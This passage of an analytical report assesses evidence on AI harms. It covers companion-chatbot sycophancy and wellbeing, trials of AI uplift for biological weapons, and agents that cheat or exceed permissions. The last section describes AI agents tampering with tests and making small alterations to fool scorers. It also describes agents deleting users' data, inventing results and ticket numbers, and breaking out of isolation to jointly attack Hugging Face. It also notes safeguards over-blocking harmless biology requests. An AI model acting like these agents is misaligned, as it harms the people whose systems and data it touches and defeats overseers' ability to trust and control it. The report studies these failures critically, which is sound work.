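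OpenAI's other tests also showed improvement. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the new version as 91% compliant with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers, but they agreed with one another about the right reply in only 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the kind of distress.

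### What tests of single replies miss

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* is the largest study of recorded AI incidents involving children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues classified each of the 1,331 incidents by the failure most directly involved.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable use, design or oversight of the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
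| Errors by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Poor handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In 146 incidents (11%), the main failure was that people relied on the system too much or its design misleadingly made it seem like a person. Hallucination was the main failure in only 47. Harm to children's dignity and identity, mostly through sexual images, was the most common harm, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm, with 409. Psychological harm included 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Not all of these involved chatbots, because the study also covers systems such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

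Jiao and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks can't predict most of the documented ways AI harms children. This result depends partly on how they classified the cases. Snapchat's chatbot, for example, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and they blamed the decision to offer it to children, though someone else could reasonably have blamed the model. Two team members who classified failures independently agreed only moderately, and the team treats these results as provisional.

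The argument about long conversations is stronger because it doesn't depend on the categories. A model that replies safely to 99.9% of messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of giving at least one unsafe reply over 1,000 messages, even if its safeguards never weaken. Testing replies one at a time also can't detect a child's growing dependence on a chatbot if each reply is acceptable.

OpenAI now tests for some of this. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model short notes about earlier warning signs, including some from separate conversations. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The work covers suicide, self-harm and violence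 towards others, but not gradual dependence.

Most safety tests also assume adult users (Kong, *Child Safety in Generative AI*, 2026), although a survey found that 72% of American adolescents had used AI companions. Kong tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter meant to catch unsafe messages, and each missed about half of the unsafe prompts. But the prompts concerned education, and more than half were about cheating, so the result is weak evidence of how such filters handle a child in distress.

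### What experiments find about wellbeing

Lawsuits and incident reports describe cases that went badly wrong. Experiments on more typical users have produced mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. Talking to the companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The benefit seemed to come from feeling heard.

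Another study found that texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The comparison may have favoured the humans, who had met briefly in person beforehand. A six-week study found that a chatbot designed to support wellbeing helped students more than having no app, but it couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of having a regular activity.

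*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided that problem. Over 21 days, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had one group chat with Replika and another play word games. They found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships.

Heavy use looks more worrying. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found in 2025 that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it used text or voice, but people chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), heavy and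 emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, especially for people who already lack support.

These studies suggest that a few weeks with a companion chatbot is unlikely to do large harm to the average user, but they can't rule out severe harm to a few. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 200 chatbot users has about a 2% chance of including at least one such person. At the same rate, it would seriously harm 100,000 of a billion users.

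### Why a known problem went untested

Strauss and colleagues found nothing on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them in the papers they searched, although researchers had by then been measuring sycophancy for more than two years. The search had no terms for companionship, so it could have missed some papers, and the sample ended in March 2025, before most of the lawsuits. But the Belgian death and the Italian order had been public for two years, so researchers had reasons to make the connection.

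Part of the gap exists because the harm develops slowly and university researchers lack access to company records. The conversations are also private, even from people close to the user. While Rottenberg was alive, her family did not know what she had told ChatGPT.

None of this explains why OpenAI missed the problem, since it had the records. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it had research projects on emotional reliance, but its launch tests covered neither. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI also checked its most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did test answers about suicide and health, but it said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus".

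The way researchers divided up the subject probably mattered too. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy mainly as a problem of accuracy, in which the truth conflicts with the user's beliefs. Psychologists separately studied AI companions and loneliness. The same tendency can produce a flattering answer about a poem and a reply that confirms a delusion, but a researcher who only checks facts will not see how the second reply affects the user.

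This is a clearer case of neglect by AI developers and safety researchers than Robodebt or most deepfake abuse, because the failure lay within their expertise. They knew the mechanism by 2023, the possible harm included death, and a basic test would have taken little effort. Within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. It did not have to give up its tests for biological weapons, so fear of catastrophe is a weak excuse for not testing for these harms earlier.

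Other researchers are now paying more attention. In October 2026, psychologists, lawyers, parents and campaigners met in North Carolina for what Chatterjee (2026) called the first annual conference on AI and human psychology in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*. Researchers will still need company data to detect rare harm. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT by giving them to different groups of users. When it tested the GPT-4o update this way, it looked at ratings and patterns of use. It could also check whether signs of distress become more common over the following months. If one version raised the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%, detecting the change reliably would take roughly 1.1 million people in each group. That is far too many for a university experiment, but the two groups together would make up only about 0.2% of a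 billion users.

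## AI help with biological weapons

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it tested its most advanced models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. There seems to be no public record of a biological attack in which an AI model made a real difference. Companies still devote a large part of their safety testing to this risk because a contagious disease could kill millions.

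### How the concern became policy

Biological attacks have always taken skill. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by posting letters containing anthrax, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a government biodefence scientist. If a chatbot could provide some of that expertise, many more people might be able to attempt an attack.

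In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that AI could help people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. That September, Anthropic adopted a policy that ties its safeguards to tests of dangerous abilities. President Biden then signed an executive order that required an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk, and in December OpenAI published a policy similar to Anthropic's, called the Preparedness Framework.

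In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, began testing whether GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks in biological research, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). The laboratory pointed out that earlier experiments had looked at how people did on written tasks.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company did so because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons.

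### How much attention it gets

No public total seems to exist for spending on this risk, so any estimate must rely on partial evidence. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI's description of the model's biological abilities runs from page 7 to page 22. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of academic, industry and government experts held with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded early work on superintelligence.

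Only one of the 2,182 safety papers from AI conferences that Silva and Oduro examined was mainly about biological risk. This count misses work that biologists publish elsewhere, and some work that is kept private so that it doesn't help attackers. Still, attention to this risk seems to come mostly from a few companies, governments and specialist funders, and much less from AI researchers in general.

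### Early comparisons

A chatbot that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the same explanation is easy to find online. Researchers therefore compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet, and call the first group's advantage *uplift*.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, was one of the first to compare attack plans made with and without a chatbot. According to Walsh (2024), 15 groups of three people planned attacks in four scenarios. All had the internet, and eight also had a chatbot. DailyAI reports that the plans made with a chatbot were marginally less viable and that no group produced a workable one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought a stronger version of this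 conclusion went too far, because the study tested only planning. With so few groups, the study could also have missed any effect that was not very large.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. They answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

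Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. The biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the public version might have helped them less. OpenAI also found that sensitive information was easier to get online than it had expected, which leaves less for a chatbot to add.

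### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well people could do hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Three of the tasks made up the core of a process for producing a virus, and the study used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

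The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
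| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. The difference in the last row was, but the researchers made many comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones.

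Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical skill by watching someone. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, which is hard for a novice to notice.

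### What the result can exclude

The success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with models as without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6. The interval is wide because almost nobody in either group succeeded. If models had really doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

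Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The trial rules out the 27% figure, because at that rate the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. But it can't rule out that models multiply the success rate by 2.25, as the two predictions together imply.

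Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks, which gave a more precise estimate. On a typical task, models multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The pooled estimate suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not triple a novice's chances, though they may well have improved them a little.

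A small improvement could still matter if an attack would be bad enough. As a rough guide:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that each succeeds × deaths from a success

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though a century would probably pass without a successful attack. If models multiply the chance of success by 1.4, they add 400 expected deaths a year. They would prevent 260 at the low end of the plausible range and add 1,620 at the high end. These inputs are invented, and success at a laboratory task is a poor predictor of success at an attack. The example only shows that a study can find no significant difference and still leave unanswered most of what a government would want to know.

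The trial's conditions may also have made models look more or less useful than they would be to an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so participants did not have to find their own. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and learn to use the models better.

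### Why newer models need new trials

Models already help novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that the experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

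This fits with the laboratory trial if the main obstacles are physical skill and knowing what to ask. A better model might help with both, for example by asking the user for a photograph and spotting the mistake in it. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back.

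The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and Anthropic alone has released several generations since then. The trial is therefore good evidence about the danger in mid-2025 but fairly weak evidence about the danger now.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

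In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has reached the lower threshold, CB-1. It treats its recent models as if they had, including Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from October. Readers could easily mistake the statement that a model "meets" CB-1 for a measurement, when it is mostly a precaution.

It has become harder to judge whether models meet the higher threshold. Anthropic (2026) said its June decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short was much less clear than its decisions about earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from 1 September, reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgment. Opus 5.5, released the same month, had similar weaknesses and made scientific errors that users without expertise did not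 notice.

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The evidence came partly from teams that worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

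Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have changed it, and doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, criticised Anthropic for relying on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for outsiders to check.

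### Whether the story outran the evidence

Critics can point out that companies and governments wrote biological risk into their policies in 2023, before Mouton and colleagues' final results and OpenAI's experiment came out in January 2024. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that people who have instructions still have to do the hard laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial supports his objection, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

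Safeguards can also block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards were active in under 5% of sessions on average, across all topics, and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months after the launch, the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring riskier work such as virology. If the change let no dangerous requests through, at least that share of the earlier blocks was unnecessary. Some of them probably delayed useful research.

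Defenders reply that nobody should have to wait for an attack. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects the idea that it could "wait and see" before choosing its safeguards. Someone who relies on the lack of past attacks may be making the same mistake as Kates's flood-plain residents, who prepared only for floods they remembered. Incident databases also leave out successful prevention, such as when a person gives up after a chatbot refuses to help.

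Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that existing models can guide a motivated person towards a weapon. RAND also published this paper, a year after Mouton and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. Models had improved in between, but the two papers also used different kinds of evidence. Brent and McKelvey gave examples of the guidance models can provide, while Mouton and colleagues compared what people produced with and without a model's help. Good guidance is necessary for uplift, but the laboratory trial showed that it isn't sufficient.

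The defenders are right that a lack of attacks is weak evidence of safety. But the argument that prevention leaves no trace could justify almost any amount of spending on almost any imagined danger. Trials avoid this problem because researchers can switch the safeguards off. Filters cannot explain the low success rate in Hong and colleagues' trial because they were off.

A biological attack could kill many people, so it was reasonable in 2023 to start measuring the risk before anyone had been hurt. At the time, there was not enough evidence to say confidently that chatbots had already made attacks much easier, and plans written by a few teams were not enough to confidently rule it out.

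### Evidence that does not require an attack

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would help most. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. It should also include people with some training, who may be better at using a model's advice. The present level of attention would look too low if novices with models started to finish the core tasks about as often as trained students, and too high if several generations of models did better on written tests without helping anyone in the laboratory.

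Companies could also publish how many users seem to have seriously sought help with a weapon, and how far they got. Expert reviewers would have to separate these users from students and novelists, and might miss a careful attacker who hid their purpose. The count would still be a better guide to how likely such misuse is than the number of blocked requests, most of which may be innocent. Studies of past plots could show whether the plotters lacked knowledge, materials or the will to continue. Capable chatbots are a greater concern if the obstacle was often knowledge.

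The answer may also depend on the kind of spending. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* plans for faster medical countermeasures, earlier warnings and better diagnostics. These would help in a natural pandemic even if AI never assists an attacker, much like the general emergency services that Schneier preferred to guarding against movie plots. Blocking a biologist's question is worthwhile only if the danger from AI is real, so justifying it requires much stronger evidence about how much models help attackers.

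## AI agents that cheat on tasks and exceed their permissions

In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the way, and the system learned to get as many points as possible. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, without finishing the race. On average it scored about 20% more than human players. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions the boat in its account of how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers.

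The boat is an example of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated in the same year with a robot that covers up a mess. Training makes a system repeat whatever scored well, and the score is a stand-in for what the developers want. If finishing the race earns 100 points and circling earns 120, training favours circling. The system doesn't have to be clever to find such a loophole if it gets enough tries. If it has a one in a thousand chance of finding the loophole on each attempt, it will find it about ten times in 10,000 attempts, and each success makes the next one more likely.

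Researchers collected these cases for years. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list that grew to dozens of entries. One program paused Tetris just before losing so that the game never ended. In another case, people judged a simulated robot hand through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The examples were funny and harmless, and developers could fix each one by changing the game or the score.

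### From games to everyday tasks

An AI agent completes a task by taking many actions in software on its own, so it can often alter the test it is given. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of its 123 runs. Because the models could not have won fairly, these rates are weak evidence of how often they would cheat at a task they could do.

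By 2026 cheating had become a routine problem for people who test models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get round the rules, and that GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%. NIST, the American standards agency, has warned that cheating may increasingly threaten the integrity of such tests. A model that cheats on a test of hacking skill may get credit for a task it never did, and so look more dangerous than it is. It may also have shown a different skill that the test wasn't meant to measure.

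Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or other language models to spot it, and that both make mistakes. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and has a program record each time an agent uses one. This count is reliable, but it covers only the planted loopholes, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

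The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures for the newest models with other figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

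| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This is closer to carelessness with other people's property than to exploiting a scoring rule, so the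 measure is broader than reward hacking in the strict sense.

The differences between companies suggest that developers can do a lot about cheating. But an average of 4% could mean that a model cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. The rates also can't be applied directly to everyday use. At a rate of 0.8%, a company whose agents did a million tasks a day would have 8,000 cases of cheating daily. Most everyday tasks probably offer fewer temptations than a scenario written to test for cheating, but a model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

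AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on a different test of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same family as the one with the lowest rate. GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI may have improved the later version, or the two tests may measure different things.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, discusses the worry that small cheats predict worse behaviour when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

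### What users report

Tests can't show how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to find out from users' online posts. Their project, the Loss of Control Observatory, receives funding from AISI and looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) and related behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports the project's first results, which cover 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

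The study searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, used words for deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. A better model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
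| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

The paper's summary describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the instructions for the first screening were to keep anything doubtful, and fewer than one in 200 of these posts contained good evidence. A score of 0 means a post is irrelevant, and 3 means an ordinary mistake explains the behaviour at least as well as scheming does. A score of 5 means there is clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, though it may be partial, minor or of doubtful credibility. A score of 9 requires unmistakable evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour outside a test.

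Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, and none scored 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintained it, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

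The 698 incidents are therefore not all cases of scheming. An agent that openly ignores an order counts as "scheming-related", because misalignment without concealment may be a step towards scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that some incidents did combine misalignment with concealment, mostly when agents deceived users about work they had not done, but that it is hard to be sure about any single case.

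The scoring is another weak point. The team tested it on 52 posts, and Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers matched each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect a rare error, and rare errors matter a great deal when nearly all the posts are irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 irrelevant posts, that would produce about 456 false reports, half of the 895.

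Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue from this that growing interest in the subject can't explain the whole increase.

That is reasonable, but the comparison corrects for how much people talk about AI misbehaviour, not for how much they use agents. Several popular agents came out during those five months. If people gave agents roughly three times as much work, and agents misbehaved as often per task as before, that would explain the difference. People who post on X about AI are also unusually interested in its failures, and they may have become better at documenting them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the rise.

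Later counts do not show steady growth. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. June must therefore have had only a little over 150. The July figure, which may be a record, is close to the 319 that the team counted in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count fell by about half in the spring and recovered in July, when a much larger incident was in the news.

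### Deleted databases and invented results

Most of these incidents are mundane. One coding agent deleted the systems behind a live service, along with two and a half years of students' work. Another misunderstood a request to clear temporary files and wiped a user's whole drive, which held years of photographs. Amazon's cloud computing business had a 13-hour outage after an agent decided to delete and rebuild part of its systems, although the full details are not public. An agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored several orders to stop.

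Other agents made things up. One repeatedly said it had fixed a fault when it had not, then invented data to make the repair seem to work. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The chatbot Grok told a user for months that human teams were reviewing suggested edits, and gave ticket numbers and deadlines, though it had no such teams to send them to.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the more harmful cases are the hardest to attribute to scheming. An agent that wipes a drive may have misread the instruction. An invented ticket number could be a deliberate deception or a hallucination, and it doesn't settle the matter if the model later admits to deception, because models can also make up plausible explanations of their own behaviour. The user's photographs are lost whether or not the agent was scheming, and a backup would have helped in either case.

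A second collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, shows a similar pattern on other websites. It has published 3,607 reports from two discussion forums and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and a report can belong to more than one.

| Category | Reports | Share |
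|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 7% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6% |
| Hidden backdoors | 15 | 0.4% |

About 79% of the reports involved either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% involved severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the shares partly reflect what users notice. Users can easily spot a missing folder but may mistake a successful cheat for finished work, so reward hacking is probably more common than its 6% share suggests.

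### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have.

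The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices. They read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a task. METR bases its descriptions of what agents believed or wanted on this text and on what the agents did.

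METR found that about 1,200 agents got past the limits meant to separate them and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the hidden codes by other means, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would reject codes obtained the wrong way. METR thinks they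 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

The agents were organised, though not perfectly. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Agents had made small alterations to at least 7% of the records METR studied, to test whether they could fool the scoring. In every case METR saw, the agent's reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer rather than human readers.

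Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Others hesitated before joining in. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Later experiments suggest that agents are much more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat successfully. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Among agents told that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still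 cheated. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company that runs many agents together may therefore achieve little by catching a cheat unless it also hides the cheat from the other agents.

The harm from the July attack was limited, considering how far the agents got. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied some private test data to a public page. They then took full control of a group of research computers back at OpenAI. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying his company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

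Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff got their first alert about it three days later. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several such signs.

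METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential material. They were limited to seven questions that METR and the company had agreed on. There was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR says it is not confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. It also admits that it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

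### Tens of thousands of what?

The Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total combines incidents from real use with incidents from tests, including tests in which people were trying to make a model misbehave. Some of the attempts failed, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

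The rate of misbehavior also depends on how many test runs companies carry out, which Mills puts at hundreds of thousands or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 4% for 500,000 runs but 0.04% for 50 million. Neither rate would describe ordinary use unless someone separated the incidents in tests from the rest. If 19,000 of the 20,000 came from tests designed to provoke a model, only the other 1,000 would be of much use for judging what customers face.

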